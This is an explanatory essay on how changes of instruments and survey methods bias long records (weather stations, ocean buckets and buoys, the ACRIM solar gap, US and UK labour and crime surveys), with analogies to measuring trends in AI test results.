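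The hardest history had a break every ten years on average. Most of the breaks were small, and many had the same sign. All the variants adjusted the trend in the right direction, but not by enough. The breaks they missed tended to have the same sign as the ones they detected, so part of the bias stayed in the record. The undetected breaks also affected the neighbouring stations that the algorithm used to estimate its adjustments. Williams and colleagues concluded that the corrected American record probably still understates the warming of daily highs.

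A European research programme called HOME compared many methods on the same data. Venema, Mestre and colleagues (2012), in *Benchmarking homogenization algorithms for monthly data*, describe the test. Venema alone generated the artificial networks, each with 5, 9 or 15 stations and 100 years of data, and added breaks, gaps, outliers and local drifts. Participants submitted 25 sets of corrected records before he revealed the truth. The typical errors in temperature trends, in °C per century, included these:

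| Method | Single stations | Average of each network |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.19 | 0.53 |
| PRODIGE, monthly version | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| MASH, main entry | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| NOAA's pairwise algorithm | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| A method that uses no neighbours | 2.52 | 1.15 |

The last method more than doubled the errors. It looks for breaks in each station's record without comparing it with other records, so it cannot distinguish a change of thermometer from a change of climate. An analyst who searches a single published series of AI failure rates for suspicious jumps has the same problem.

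NOAA's algorithm reduced the error for single stations by about 40% but hardly improved the network averages. It detected only 34% of the years with breaks, though it almost never flagged a year without one. The test networks were also small, so it had far fewer neighbouring stations to use than it has in the United States. Venema and colleagues add that breaks at different stations were less alike in the test than in real networks, so the averages contained less error for any method to remove.

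Finding more breaks did not guarantee a better trend. The method ACMANT detected 50% of the break years and PRODIGE only 39%, yet ACMANT's error in station trends was twice as large. Anyone evaluating a correction method should therefore test the corrected trend. After Venema revealed the breaks, ACMANT's developer submitted an improved version with an error of 0.23°C per century, lower than that of any complete entry submitted blind, before the breaks were known. Venema and colleagues warn that the developer had tuned this version on the benchmark, so it might do less well on real data.

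AI testers could run the same kind of trial with stored answers whose correct labels they know. One person would secretly change the grader or the mix of tasks at certain points, and others would try to recover the true trend from the scores.

### The US Climate Reference Network

NOAA began building a second network in 2001, partly in response to criticism of the old stations. The US Climate Reference Network has 114 stations in the contiguous United States, all far from any town. Each has three calibrated sensors that take a reading every two seconds and transmit the data by satellite, so there are no observers whose habits could change. NOAA staff maintain the stations and monitor them for faults.

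Hausfather and colleagues used this network to check the corrections for January 2004 to August 2015. They first reran the pairwise algorithm without the reference stations, so that those stations could not influence the adjustments. They then compared 651 pairs, each made up of an old station and a reference station within 100 miles. The adjustments brought the old stations' trends much closer to those of the paired reference stations. Before adjustment, trends also differed far more between neighbouring old stations than between neighbouring reference stations. After adjustment, these differences were about the same size in both networks.

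This is good evidence that the algorithm corrects individual stations properly, but weaker evidence that it corrects the national trend. No large change affected the old network as a whole in those years, so the adjustments hardly altered the national average, and the comparison could not show whether the raw or the adjusted version was more accurate. The corrections that most affect the century-long trend apply to the decades before the reference network existed.

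The comparison also revealed an error that the algorithm had missed. Daily highs rose more slowly at the old stations than at the reference stations, in both the raw and the adjusted data, and the gap widened steadily. Hausfather and colleagues suspect the instruments are the cause, because the reference stations have fans that draw air past the sensors and most of the old stations do not. If they are right, neighbouring stations share this bias, so only a comparison with an outside standard could reveal it.

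### Do the adjustments create the warming?

The corrections have a large effect on the American trend. Menne and colleagues give these figures for 1895–2007, in °C per decade (the last column is the average of the other two):

| | Daily highs | Daily lows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.036 |
| Corrected for reading times | 0.033 | 0.076 | 0.055 |
| Fully corrected | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.070 |

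About half of the reported warming therefore comes from the adjustments, but the evidence is strongly against critics' claim that NOAA created it. The bias from reading times follows from how the thermometers work, and hourly data confirm it. Williams and colleagues also ran the pairwise algorithm on data without the reading-time correction. The standard version still produced almost the same trend in daily highs as with the correction, because it had corrected for the bias by comparing neighbouring stations.

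The adjustments also reduce the warming trend where instruments inflated it. Electronic sensors gave higher daily lows, and for 1979–2010 all 100 variants lowered the trend in daily lows from 0.31°C per decade to between 0.20 and 0.29. As an outside check, *An Intercomparison of Temperature Trends in the U.S. Historical Climatology Network* (Vose, Applequist and colleagues, 2012) compared the adjusted record with six reanalyses, which reconstruct past weather by combining many kinds of observations in a weather model. The adjusted record showed warming of 0.327°C per decade between 1979 and 2008, and the reanalyses averaged 0.342°C.

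The size of the correction is less certain than its direction. For daily highs between 1900 and 2010, the raw trend is 0.001°C per decade. The 100 variants gave trends from 0.015 to 0.055°C per decade when they started from the raw data. All of these are higher than the raw trend, but the highest is almost four times the lowest.

The American corrections hardly affect the global trend. The contiguous United States covers about 1.6% of the Earth's surface, so doubling its trend adds less than 1% to global warming over the same period. Elsewhere, some adjustments increase the warming and others reduce it, and corrections to early ship measurements reduce the long-term global trend. When the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, accused climate scientists of adjusting Arctic records upwards, Skeptical Science, a website that answers such claims, replied that the largest adjustments were in the high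 Arctic and reduced the warming. It conceded that Iceland was a difficult case. Icelandic stations have few neighbours, and ocean currents may give the island a different climate from Greenland or Scotland. Berkeley Earth, a separate research group, adjusted the same stations quite differently.

A more serious criticism is that the adjustments are unstable. *Evaluation of the Homogenization Adjustments Applied to European Temperature Records* (O'Neill et al., 2022) examines the record of Valentia Observatory in Ireland in five updates of NOAA's global dataset from 2011 to 2015. The breaks the algorithm identified and the adjustments it made were inconsistent from one update to the next. None of the breaks matched the four events that the observers had documented, and the algorithm missed a major station move in 1892 in every update.

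Some instability in the adjustments is normal, because NOAA recalculates them as new data arrive. A few more months of data from a neighbouring station can move a borderline break above or below the detection threshold. NOAA also changes the program. According to its data centre, NCEI, version 2.5 of the American dataset, from October 2012, included changes to both the underlying data and the code. Because each adjustment applies to all earlier values, a break that the algorithm first detects in 2014 can alter the published temperature for 1900.

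These changes matter much less for a national average than for one station. In tests by Williams and colleagues, variants of the algorithm that made different decisions about individual breaks still moved the national trend in the same direction. But those tests used a dense American network, and in HOME's small European-style networks the same algorithm left more than half of the error in station trends. A researcher who needs the history of a single place such as Valentia should therefore check the automatic adjustments against the observers' notes.

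## Ocean temperature and solar output from overlapping instruments

American weather stations changed sensors on different dates, so NOAA could correct each station by comparing it with its neighbours. This comparison works less well at sea, where most instruments keep moving, and hardly at all in space, where only a few satellites measure the Sun. Scientists in both fields depend on overlap runs instead. The adjustments are small, but some have been as large as the trends they were looking for.

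### Buckets, engine intakes and buoys

Before the Second World War, sailors usually measured the sea's temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and putting a thermometer in it. Evaporation cools the water in a bucket, so these readings tend to be too low. Later ships increasingly measured the water they pumped in to cool their engines, and heat from the engine room tends to make those readings too high. Drifting buoys, with sensors directly in the water, have since become the main source of measurements. *Assessing recent warming using instrumentally homogeneous sea surface temperature records* (Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues, 2017) reports that ships supplied 80% of the measurements in 1990 and buoys supplied 80% in 2015.

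On average, modern ships record water temperatures about 0.12°C higher than buoys do. NOAA estimated this offset by finding ships and buoys that had measured nearly the same water at nearly the same time and averaging the differences. Individual differences vary by much more than 0.12°C, so the estimate needs many pairs. If the differences had a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the average of 10,000 independent pairs would have a standard error of 1.5 / √10,000 = 0.015°C. The real error is larger, because one ship with a faulty sensor can contribute many pairs. Britain's Met Office found the same average offset in its own analysis.

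A constant offset would not affect the trend if the mix of instruments stayed the same. But suppose that the buoys are correct, that the ocean warmed by 0.25°C between 1990 and 2015, and that an analyst simply averages all the readings:

| | 1990 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| True temperature, relative to 1990 | 0 | +0.250°C |
| Share of readings from ships | 80% | 20% |
| Error from ships (share × 0.12°C) | +0.096°C | +0.024°C |
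| Recorded temperature | +0.096°C | +0.274°C |

The record shows 0.178°C of warming, 29% less than the real change, although neither type of instrument has drifted. A developer who sent a growing share of answers to a more lenient AI judge would create a false improvement in the same way.

An analyst can correct the record by adding 0.12°C to every buoy reading, as NOAA did, or by subtracting 0.12°C from every ship reading. The two corrected records differ by a constant 0.12°C, so they have the same trend.

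### NOAA's revision of 2015

NOAA's earlier ocean dataset did not correct for the offset or adjust ship readings taken after 1941. In June 2015 a NOAA team led by Thomas Karl published global trends based on a revised version. The revision drew attention because it bore on the "hiatus", a reported slowdown in global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had estimated that the surface warmed between 1998 and 2012 at a third to a half of the rate since 1951. Climate scientists had proposed several physical explanations, such as changes in ocean circulation.

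The revision changed the trends as follows (in °C per decade):

| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Land, 1998–2012 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| Ocean, 1998–2012 | 0.014 | 0.075 |
| Whole globe, 1998–2012 | 0.039 | 0.086 |
| Whole globe, 1951–2012 | 0.117 | 0.129 |

Almost all of the change came from the ocean data. Between 2000 and 2014, the revised ocean trend was 0.064°C per decade higher than the earlier one. The largest part of that increase, 0.030°C, came from extending NOAA's ship corrections to the present. NOAA did this because improved records showed that some ships still used buckets to sample seawater, and it based the corrections on the air temperatures that ships measure at night. The buoy offset added 0.014°C, and giving the more accurate buoys extra weight added 0.012°C.

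Karl's team concluded that the data no longer supported a slowdown. The table supports a weaker claim, since the revised trend for 1998–2012 is still only two thirds of the trend since 1951, up from one third before the revision. Much of the remaining gap depends on the choice of years. The period began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that raises global temperatures, and starting from an unusually warm year lowers the trend. Adding 2013 and 2014 raised the revised trend to 0.106°C per decade, close to the 0.113°C for 1950–1999.

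Critics responded on the day the results appeared. *Has NOAA 'busted' the pause in global warming?* (Curry, 2015) included the objection that the new trend was an outlier, because records of temperatures higher in the atmosphere did not show it. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, pointed out that even the revised trend for 1998–2014 was lower than the trend in about 98% of 108 climate model runs. Neither objection shows that the ship and buoy corrections were wrong, because the air several kilometres up can warm at a different rate from the sea surface, and a model can overestimate warming even if the measurements are perfect.

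### A check with one type of instrument at a time

Hausfather and colleagues tested the revision against records that needed no adjustment between ships and buoys. They used separate records from drifting buoys, satellites that measure infrared radiation from the sea surface, and Argo floats, which are robotic instruments that measure temperature at different depths. Each record has weaknesses, but a changing mix of ships and buoys can't distort it.

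NOAA's earlier dataset showed the ocean warming by 0.07°C per decade from 1997 to 2015, and the revised one showed 0.12°C. The warming rates in the buoy and satellite records did not differ significantly from the revised rate, but both were significantly higher than the earlier one.

NOAA's revised dataset used the same buoys and gave them extra weight, so its agreement with the buoys is not independent evidence. The agreement does show that a much simpler method leads to the same result. The satellite data are a stronger test, since NOAA did not use them in the revision. The satellite record was experimental and not fully independent of the buoys, but it closely matched an independent satellite record that ran until 2011. The Argo floats had good coverage only from 2005. Two of the three Argo analyses supported the revision, and the third was compatible with both the original and revised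 NOAA datasets.

The comparison also showed that the Met Office's trend of 0.09°C per decade was too low, even though the Met Office had already corrected for the offset between ships and buoys. The likely reason is that the ships' readings started about 0.1°C warmer than the buoys' but rose more slowly, particularly after 2010, as fewer ships took measurements and more of them used other kinds of sensors. A fixed offset can't correct for a difference that changes over time. NOAA's revised dataset mostly avoided the problem by relying more on buoys.

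The Met Office's published uncertainty range did not cover the error either. The Met Office issues 100 versions of its record, each with a different plausible set of corrections. This method accounts only for the errors its designers thought to include, and all 100 versions showed less warming than the buoys.

### Cold readings from the early twentieth century

Scientists have no buoy or satellite data from the period when ships' crews measured ocean temperature with buckets, so they must compare the bucket readings with other measurements that should agree. Sippel, Kent and colleagues (2024), in *Early-twentieth-century cold bias in ocean surface temperature observations*, used weather stations on land. They trained a statistical model to estimate the global average temperature from patchy measurements, using climate simulations where the true average is known. They then applied the model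 separately to the real land data and the real ocean data.

Temperature estimates based on land data and ocean data agree closely for most of the record. The land-based estimate shows 1.06°C of warming from 1850–1900 to 2011–2020, and the ocean-based estimate shows 1.10°C. But between about 1900 and 1930, the ocean-based estimate is on average 0.26°C colder. Natural variation is unlikely to explain this gap, because it is far larger than in any comparable period of 602 climate simulations.

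A better explanation is how sailors used their buckets. American observers had instructions to leave the thermometer in the water on deck for at least three minutes, which gave the sample time to cool. Readings that probably came from American ships were more than 1°C below the modern average for the same places, while British readings were about 0.5°C below it. Each country's share of the data changed rapidly in these years, and many ships switched from wooden buckets to canvas ones, which insulate less well. The standard corrections vary smoothly over time and apply worldwide, so they can't account for abrupt changes in individual fleets.

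Sippel and colleagues attribute most of the gap to such errors. They assume that the land record is more reliable in this period, which is plausible because its corrections are smaller. Corals and other natural temperature records also show no worldwide ocean cooling at that time. But they do show cooling in the western Atlantic, and nighttime air temperatures measured on ships show a cold spell until about 1915, so part of the cold may be real.

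Correcting the bias would lower the estimated rate of warming between 1900 and 1940, bringing it closer to what climate models simulate. Some of the rapid warming that researchers had tried to explain by natural causes may have come from changes in the buckets and fleets used to measure ocean temperature. The correction would not change estimates of total warming since the nineteenth century, because the affected years lie between the periods that scientists compare.

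### The gap in the solar record

Total solar irradiance is the power of the sunlight reaching each square metre facing the Sun at the top of the atmosphere, adjusted to the Earth's average distance from the Sun. It is about 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²) and rises and falls by roughly 1 W/m² over the 11-year sunspot cycle. Scientists therefore look for a long-term trend by comparing the quiet periods, or minima, between cycles.

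Satellites have measured irradiance since 1978, but no single instrument has lasted throughout, and their readings of the absolute level differ by more than any plausible trend. Two of the best instruments were ACRIM-1 and ACRIM-2, which could check their own sensors for ageing. NASA planned to launch ACRIM-2 while ACRIM-1 was still working, but the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 delayed the launch, as Scafetta, Willson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Modeling Quiet Solar Luminosity Variability from TSI Satellite Measurements and Proxy Models*. ACRIM-1 stopped in July 1989, and ACRIM-2 began measuring only in October 1991.

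To join the two records, scientists have to decide how much to add to ACRIM-2's readings, which are lower. The trend then follows directly from that choice. Calculations by Krivova, Solanki and Wenzler (2009), in *ACRIM-gap and total solar irradiance revisited*, imply that ACRIM-2's reading at the 1996 minimum was about 3.1 W/m² below ACRIM-1's at the 1986 minimum. Therefore:

change in the Sun from 1986 to 1996 = amount added to ACRIM-2 − 3.1 W/m²

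Adding 3.6 W/m² makes the Sun 0.5 W/m² brighter, adding 3.1 leaves it unchanged, and adding 2.7 makes it 0.4 dimmer. Without a direct overlap, the amount has to come from some other instrument that measured throughout the gap. There were two candidates, and they disagreed:

| | Nimbus-7 | ERBS |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | a few minutes per orbit, about three days in four | about once every two weeks |
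| Trend during the gap | +0.26 W/m² per year | −0.26 W/m² per year |
| Suspected fault | sudden increase in sensitivity | sensor damage from ultraviolet light |

Over the 2.2-year gap, the two trends differ by almost 1.2 W/m². Any false drift in the bridging instrument shifts every later value in the joined record by the same amount.

The ACRIM team, led by Richard Willson, accepted the rise in Nimbus-7's readings. The PMOD team, at an observatory in Davos, Switzerland, concluded that Nimbus-7 had become more sensitive and lowered its readings, which brought the result close to that from ERBS. *Empirical analysis of the solar contribution to global mean air surface temperature* (2009) shows how much this decision matters by building three joined records, one that follows Nimbus-7, one that follows ERBS and one halfway between. ACRIM's published record falls between the Nimbus-7 version and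 the halfway version, and PMOD's roughly matches the ERBS version. ACRIM's record shows the Sun brightening by about 0.5 W/m² between the 1986 and 1996 minima, while PMOD's changes by less than 0.06 W/m².

### Which bridge was right?

PMOD's case rests partly on an event in September 1989, when the operators switched off Nimbus-7's radiometer for several days because its output was saturated. According to Krivova and colleagues, its readings were about 0.4 W/m² higher when it resumed normal operation, and there are signs of another increase of similar size.

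The ACRIM team argues that ERBS is a less reliable bridge than Nimbus-7. ERBS's sensors were facing their first solar maximum, and the strong ultraviolet light during a maximum is known to damage sensors. Nimbus-7 had already been through a maximum 11 years earlier. Scafetta and colleagues also object that PMOD altered measurements to fit models of the Sun without consulting in detail with the teams that ran the instruments. If data have been corrected with a model, their agreement with that model can't be used as evidence for it.

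Both sides have also tried to bridge the gap without data from either satellite, by calculating the Sun's brightness from its magnetic activity. Scafetta and Willson did this in 2009 and found an increase of 0.45 W/m². Krivova and colleagues repeated the procedure with a more detailed version of the same solar model, which uses almost daily magnetic images of the Sun instead of a reconstruction from sunspot numbers. They found a decrease of 0.15 to 0.38 W/m², and still found a decrease when they varied the dates of the overlap. The more detailed model is better suited to a gap of two years, but it would miss any change in brightness that did not come from magnetism.

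Scafetta and colleagues argued in 2019 that solar models are missing something. Three models matched the satellite data from 1996 to 2016 but diverged from it between 1981 and 1996. When they adjusted the models to fit the satellite data on both sides of the gap, the increase of 0.45 W/m² reappeared. But the earlier instruments could have caused the same divergence if they had drifted, as the PMOD team believes they did.

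Most later work supports PMOD's conclusion. *Revisiting the SATIRE-S irradiance reconstruction* (2025) lists the change between the two minima in several records. ACRIM's record shows an increase of 0.48 ± 0.21 W/m², while three others show increases of 0.01 to 0.18 W/m², each smaller than its uncertainty. *A Bayesian Model for Inferring Total Solar Irradiance From Proxies and Direct Observations* (2023) combined satellite measurements with indirect signs of solar activity and estimated a change across the gap of 0.01 W/m², with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.09. The interval is narrow mainly because the model estimated Nimbus-7's drift from all its overlaps with other observations, including those outside the gap. The estimate still relies partly on the indirect signs, which the ACRIM team distrusts.

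In *Re-evaluating solar irradiance reconstructions*, Chatzistergos, Krivova and colleagues (2026) do not include ACRIM's record among the four they consider most reliable, and note that it has had no official update since 2013. They also criticise a collection of 21 irradiance records that other researchers published in 2024, because 16 of them rely on ACRIM's. Agreement among those 16 is weak evidence about the gap, since they all bridge it the same way.

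A large increase during the gap therefore looks unlikely, but the longer trend is still uncertain. *Negative trend in total solar irradiance over the satellite era* (Amdur and Huybers, 2025) reports that trends in reconstructions for 1978–2023 differ by up to 0.17 W/m² per decade, and its own analysis found a decline. *Secular Trends in Solar Irradiance* (Chatzistergos, June 2026) still described the trends in the joined records as conflicting.

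### What an overlap can and cannot settle

The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that coordinates climate measurements, has monitoring principles meant to prevent such disputes. Under these principles, operators should assess the effects of a new system before introducing it, run the old and new systems together for a suitable period, and document instruments, procedures and data processing as carefully as the data themselves. Satellite operators should also time launches to avoid gaps, overlap satellites long enough to measure the bias between instruments, and keep using working reference instruments, even on satellites that have otherwise been retired.

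Overlap alone did not prevent the solar dispute. The review *Solar irradiance measurements* (2025) correctly describes the record since 1978 as an uninterrupted series of overlapping instruments. Nimbus-7 and ERBS were both running when ACRIM-1 stopped and when ACRIM-2 started, but neither was stable enough during the gap between them.

A good overlap can measure a constant offset very precisely, and the link error shrinks as the number of independent comparisons grows. If the two instruments' readings drift apart, the overlap shows only that at least one instrument has changed. A third instrument can help identify which one, unless it shares a fault with one of the others. An overlap also can't show that the offset will stay the same afterwards, and the Met Office's ship readings are an example of this. An AI developer who compares two judges only once, on the answers of current models,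 faces the same risk, because the offset between the judges may change when later models write differently.

The ACRIM instruments partly addressed drift by each carrying spare sensors, which were usually shielded from sunlight and so aged more slowly. The operators occasionally exposed a spare to measure how far the main sensor had deteriorated. An AI developer could similarly keep some private tasks in reserve and use them rarely. If new models improved on the regular tasks but not on equally difficult reserve tasks, the developer could reasonably suspect that the regular ones had leaked.

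## Redesigned surveys of unemployment and crime

A new questionnaire can change what people remember, what they think the interviewer wants to know, and whether they answer at all. Statistical agencies therefore often run the old and new versions of a survey side by side before they switch. But the results of this overlap can be misleading, as American officials found when they redesigned their unemployment survey in 1994.

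### The 1994 unemployment questionnaire

The US Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month and supplies the official unemployment rate. Before the redesign, its questions had not had a major revision since 1967, and some no longer suited the way people worked. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, explain that interviewers chose the opening question partly by a person's appearance. Interviewers asked someone who looked like a homemaker whether she had spent most of last week "keeping house or something else", and most other people whether they had been working. A woman with a few hours of paid work might not have thought to mention it. The new questionnaire asked specifically about any work for pay.

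Officially, a "layoff" was a temporary loss of work, but by the late 1980s most people used the word for losing a job permanently. With the new questionnaire, interviewers checked whether people who said they were laid off had a recall date or expected to return within six months. Interviewers also switched from paper forms to laptops, which could display a household's earlier answers.

From July 1992 to December 1993, the agencies tried the new method on a separate sample of 12,000 households. Unemployment was about 0.5 percentage points higher there than in the main survey, so they expected the official rate to rise by that amount after the switch.

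In January 1994 the main survey switched to the new method and the parallel households switched to the old one. If the new method raised measured unemployment, the parallel households should have had a lower rate than the main survey. Their rate was still higher, so something other than the new method must have been raising it.

The swap made it possible to separate the two effects. If *m* is the effect of the new method and *s* is the effect of being in the parallel sample, the gap between the parallel sample and the main survey should be:

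before the swap: s + m
after the swap: s − m

Half the difference between the two gaps is *m*, and half their sum is *s*. Polivka and Miller estimated that *m* was 0.08 points and *s* was 0.41, which implies these gaps:

| Period | Main survey | Parallel sample | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 to December 1993 | old method | new method | 0.49 points |
| January to May 1994 | new method | old method | 0.33 points |

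The original prediction attributed all of the first gap to the new method, but about five sixths of it came from the parallel sample. The estimated effect of the method itself is about 0.08 points, with a standard error of 0.076. Its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.23, which includes zero but not the predicted 0.5. A separate analysis based on payroll data and unemployment insurance claims also found a change of about 0.08 points.

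The parallel survey differed from the main one in several ways besides the questionnaire. Its sample represented the nation as a whole, while the main survey's also represented each state. It had its own supervisors and interviewers. According to the supervisors, its interviewers had fewer households to cover, so they had more time to follow up with people who had not responded. Interviewers and respondents may also have behaved differently because they knew they were part of an experiment.

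Polivka and Miller's calculation assumes that each method worked the same way before and after the swap. This is doubtful because only 26% of the field interviewers who used the old questionnaire in 1994 had worked with it before. In addition, 88% of the households in the parallel sample in January had previously answered the new questionnaire. This probably did little to distort the comparison, since the share fell to 50% by May without the gap shrinking.

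### Large changes behind a stable total

The overall unemployment rate hardly changed, but many of the figures behind it did. These are some of Polivka and Miller's ratios for converting old figures to the new method:

| Measure | 1993 average, old method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.8% | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Unemployment rate, men aged 65 or older | 3.2% | 1.69 |
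| Share of women with a job | 54.1% | 1.016 |
| Share of men with a job | 69.9% | 0.996 |
| Share of the unemployed without work for 15 weeks or more | 34.9% | 1.17 |
| Share of the unemployed looking for their first job | 10.0% | 0.62 |
| Share of workers who were part-time for economic reasons | 5.3% | 0.81 |

The seemingly small increase for women corresponds to about 750,000 more women with jobs. The large drop in first-time job seekers came mostly from a change in definition. The old questionnaire counted people who had only ever worked part-time as never having worked, while the new one counted any previous job. If the two series were joined, the share of first-time job seekers would appear to fall by more than a third in January 1994.

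The analyst also has to choose whether to multiply the old figures by a ratio or add a constant to them. For men aged 65 or older, Polivka and Miller estimated a ratio of 1.69 or a constant of 1.93 percentage points. Both turn the 1993 rate of 3.2% into a little over 5%. But an old rate of 5% would become 8.5% with the ratio and 6.9% with the constant. Polivka and Miller recommend ratios for comparisons over long periods, because they allow for changes in the level of unemployment. Twenty months of data can't show whether the ratio stays the same at other levels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics left its official figures unchanged and offered the adjustments only as an aid to researchers.

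### The 1992 crime survey

The US National Crime Victimization Survey asks roughly 100,000 people each year whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they never reported to the police. Its predecessor, the National Crime Survey, missed many incidents because people forgot them or did not think of them as crimes.

The old screening questions asked people whether anyone had, for example, beaten them up or threatened them with a knife or gun, but did not mention rape. The new questions gave many more reminders, such as places where an attack might have happened and objects an attacker might have used. They asked directly about rape and unwanted sexual activity, and about offences by relatives and friends. Interviewers also told people to mention an attack or threat even if they were "not certain it was a crime". More interviews took place by telephone with a computer guiding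 the interviewer, which ensured that people heard every reminder.

From January 1992 to June 1993, the Bureau of Justice Statistics used the old method for half of the sample and the new method for the other half. This allowed it to keep publishing year-to-year changes from comparable data while it introduced the new design. Kindermann, Lynch and Cantor (1997), in *Effects of the Redesign on Victimization Estimates*, compare the two halves. The rates are per 1,000 people for violent crimes and per 1,000 households for the others:

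| Crime | Old method | New method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.57 |
| Simple assault | 16.5 | 28.9 | 1.75 |
| Aggravated assault | 9.0 | 11.1 | 1.23 |
| Robbery | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.03 (not significant) |
| All violent crime | 32.1 | 47.8 | 1.49 |
| Burglary | 48.9 | 58.6 | 1.20 |
| Household theft | 195.5 | 248.2 | 1.27 |
| Motor vehicle theft | 20.1 | 18.5 | 0.92 (not significant) |

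The ratios probably differ because people recognise some incidents as crimes more readily than others. Someone robbed in the street hardly needs a reminder, but someone shoved by a relative might not think of it as an assault. The other results fit this explanation. The new method raised the measured rate of violent crime by about 80% when the victim knew the offender and by 40% when the offender was a stranger. It also raised the rate by about 80% for violent crimes that victims had not reported to the police, compared with 30% for those they had.

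Analysts can put an earlier year on the new scale by multiplying its rates by these ratios. If they used the single ratio of 1.49 for all violent crime, they would turn the old robbery rate of 5.9 into 8.8, but the new method measured 6.1. They would turn the old rape rate of 0.7 into 1.0 instead of 1.8.

A single ratio can also distort the total, because the mix of crimes changes over time. Suppose the old survey found 32.1 violent crimes per 1,000 people in some earlier year, the same as in 1992, but with 6 more robberies and 6 fewer simple assaults. The single ratio adjusts both years to 47.8, so violent crime appears unchanged. Adjusting each type of crime separately gives 43.6 for the earlier year, which means that violent crime rose by about 10% by 1992.

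The ratios also differ between groups of victims. For violent crime, the ratio was 1.6 for white people and 1.2 for Black people. Multiplying everyone's earlier rates by 1.49 would therefore raise them too much for Black people and too little for white people. In general, the redesign had the greatest effect on groups that had previously reported less crime, such as people with higher incomes.

Dividing the data more finely makes each ratio less certain. For crimes against households headed by someone aged 12 to 17, the ratio was 3.4 with a standard error of 2.7, which is too uncertain to use. Even a precise ratio from 1992 might not apply to much earlier years. If people in the 1970s were less willing to tell an interviewer about violence at home, the new questions would have had a smaller effect then, and applying the 1992 ratio would overcorrect.

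### Britain's Labour Force Survey

The British survey shows that an instrument can change even when nobody redesigns it. Thomas (2026), in *The UK's flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable*, reports that the response rate fell from 47.6% in mid-2013 to 14.6% a decade later. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had about 84,000 individual responses in the last quarter of 2019, including some it filled in from earlier interviews. By the third quarter of 2023 it had only about 44,000. People aged 50 or older made up 60% of those responses but only 47% of the population in the 2021 census. ONS suspended the survey's figures in 2023 and brought them back in February 2024.

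The agency corrects for differences in age, sex, region and housing, but people with jobs may be more or less likely to respond than similar people without jobs. McKeown and Ayoubkhani (2026), in *Building a clearer picture of the labour market*, tried to measure this by linking survey responses to payroll tax records. The survey appears to have had too few employees in 2019, too many during the worst of the pandemic, and too few again afterwards. Adjusting for this would lower the employment rate at the peak of the pandemic and raise it by 0.8 percentage points at the start of 2024, so the published figures probably understated the recovery in employment. McKeown and Ayoubkhani stress that this is early research and does not replace the official statistics.

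AI tests can have a similar weakness. If testers discard runs that crash or exceed a time limit, the measured failure rate can change when the share of discarded runs changes, because those runs may differ from the rest.

Higher incentives and more interviewers brought responses back up to about 80,000 by early 2026, but the recovery distorted the trend too. EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* reported in October 2026 that the survey showed 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while payroll records showed 92,000 fewer. ONS said the survey improvements had probably inflated growth temporarily, and it recommends the payroll data for measuring changes in employment.

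ONS plans to replace the survey with a shorter one that people mainly complete online, with help by telephone or at home for those who need it. It originally aimed to switch in March 2024. In July 2024 it extended the parallel run of the two surveys by six months to collect more data for comparing them, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025), which oversees official statistics in the UK. ONS later moved the target to November 2026. McKeown and Lambert (2026), in *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, report that an assessment in July 2026 found the new survey was not ready. ONS will carry out another full assessment in July 2027 and, if the evidence supports it, switch that November.

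The two surveys have run side by side for more than two years, but the new one has kept changing. ONS launched a much shorter questionnaire in July 2025 and made further improvements in April 2026. Each household takes part up to five times over more than a year, so a change takes time to have its full effect. Most of the parallel data therefore come from versions of the new survey that ONS no longer uses.

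The parallel run has also harmed the survey it was meant to help replace. In May and early June 2026, ONS mistakenly assigned interviewers meant for the old survey to the new one. As a result, the old survey lost about 1,200 household interviews, or 19%, according to AJ Bell's *ONS admits fresh error impacting upcoming UK jobs data*. ONS later found little effect on the headline figures but a small, noticeable effect on hours worked. McKeown and Lambert acknowledge that running both surveys at once affects the quality of each.

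ONS has also tried to compare the surveys more directly. In July 2025 it planned to invite 3,500 households that had just finished the old survey to complete the new one online. Comparing two sets of answers from the same household removes much of the random variation and can show whether people describe their work differently online. But it can't show how the two surveys differ in who responds, because all these households had agreed to the old survey's final interview. People who stay to the end tend to work fewer hours than those who drop out. Every household also answered the old survey first, so real changes in its members' work between the two surveys could be mistaken for effects of the new questionnaire.

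ONS had not published the results by April 2026, when the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) reviewed its progress. The regulator also noted that ONS had listed measures of success for the new survey but had not specified what level of quality would be good enough. Without such a level, an agency can extend an overlap run indefinitely or end it early when money runs short.

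### Designing an overlap run

The safest way to compare two versions of a survey is to assign people to them at random within one sample and give both groups the same interviewers, workloads and supervision. Any other difference between the groups is then due to chance, and the standard error accounts for it. If the groups must have separate staff, swapping the versions between them halfway through can reveal differences caused by the staff, as it did in 1994.

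AI testers can go further and give the same model both versions of a test, because a model that starts each run afresh doesn't remember its earlier answers the way a household might. The testers still have to treat both versions alike. If they watch the new test closely and restart any run that crashes, but leave the old test unattended, they repeat the mistake of giving the parallel survey's interviewers smaller workloads.

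An overlap also has to be large enough to detect the smallest shift that matters. Suppose a model fails 10% of tasks on the old test and 12% on the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 3,800 separate tasks for each version. If only the wording of the prompts has changed, they can run the same tasks both ways and count those where the result differs. If 3% of tasks change from pass to fail and 1% from fail to pass, about 780 tasks are enough.

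In the 1980s, American officials tested several recommended improvements to the unemployment survey but could not introduce them, because they had no money for a large overlap sample.

Separate adjustments need enough data in every category, not just in total. If a model fails 10 tasks of one kind on the old test and 20 on an equally large new one, the ratio is 2, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3. Testers should also choose the categories before they see the results. Otherwise they could group the tasks in several ways and keep the grouping that gives the trend they like best. They may also need to divide the results by model, because a new grader can affect some models more than others.
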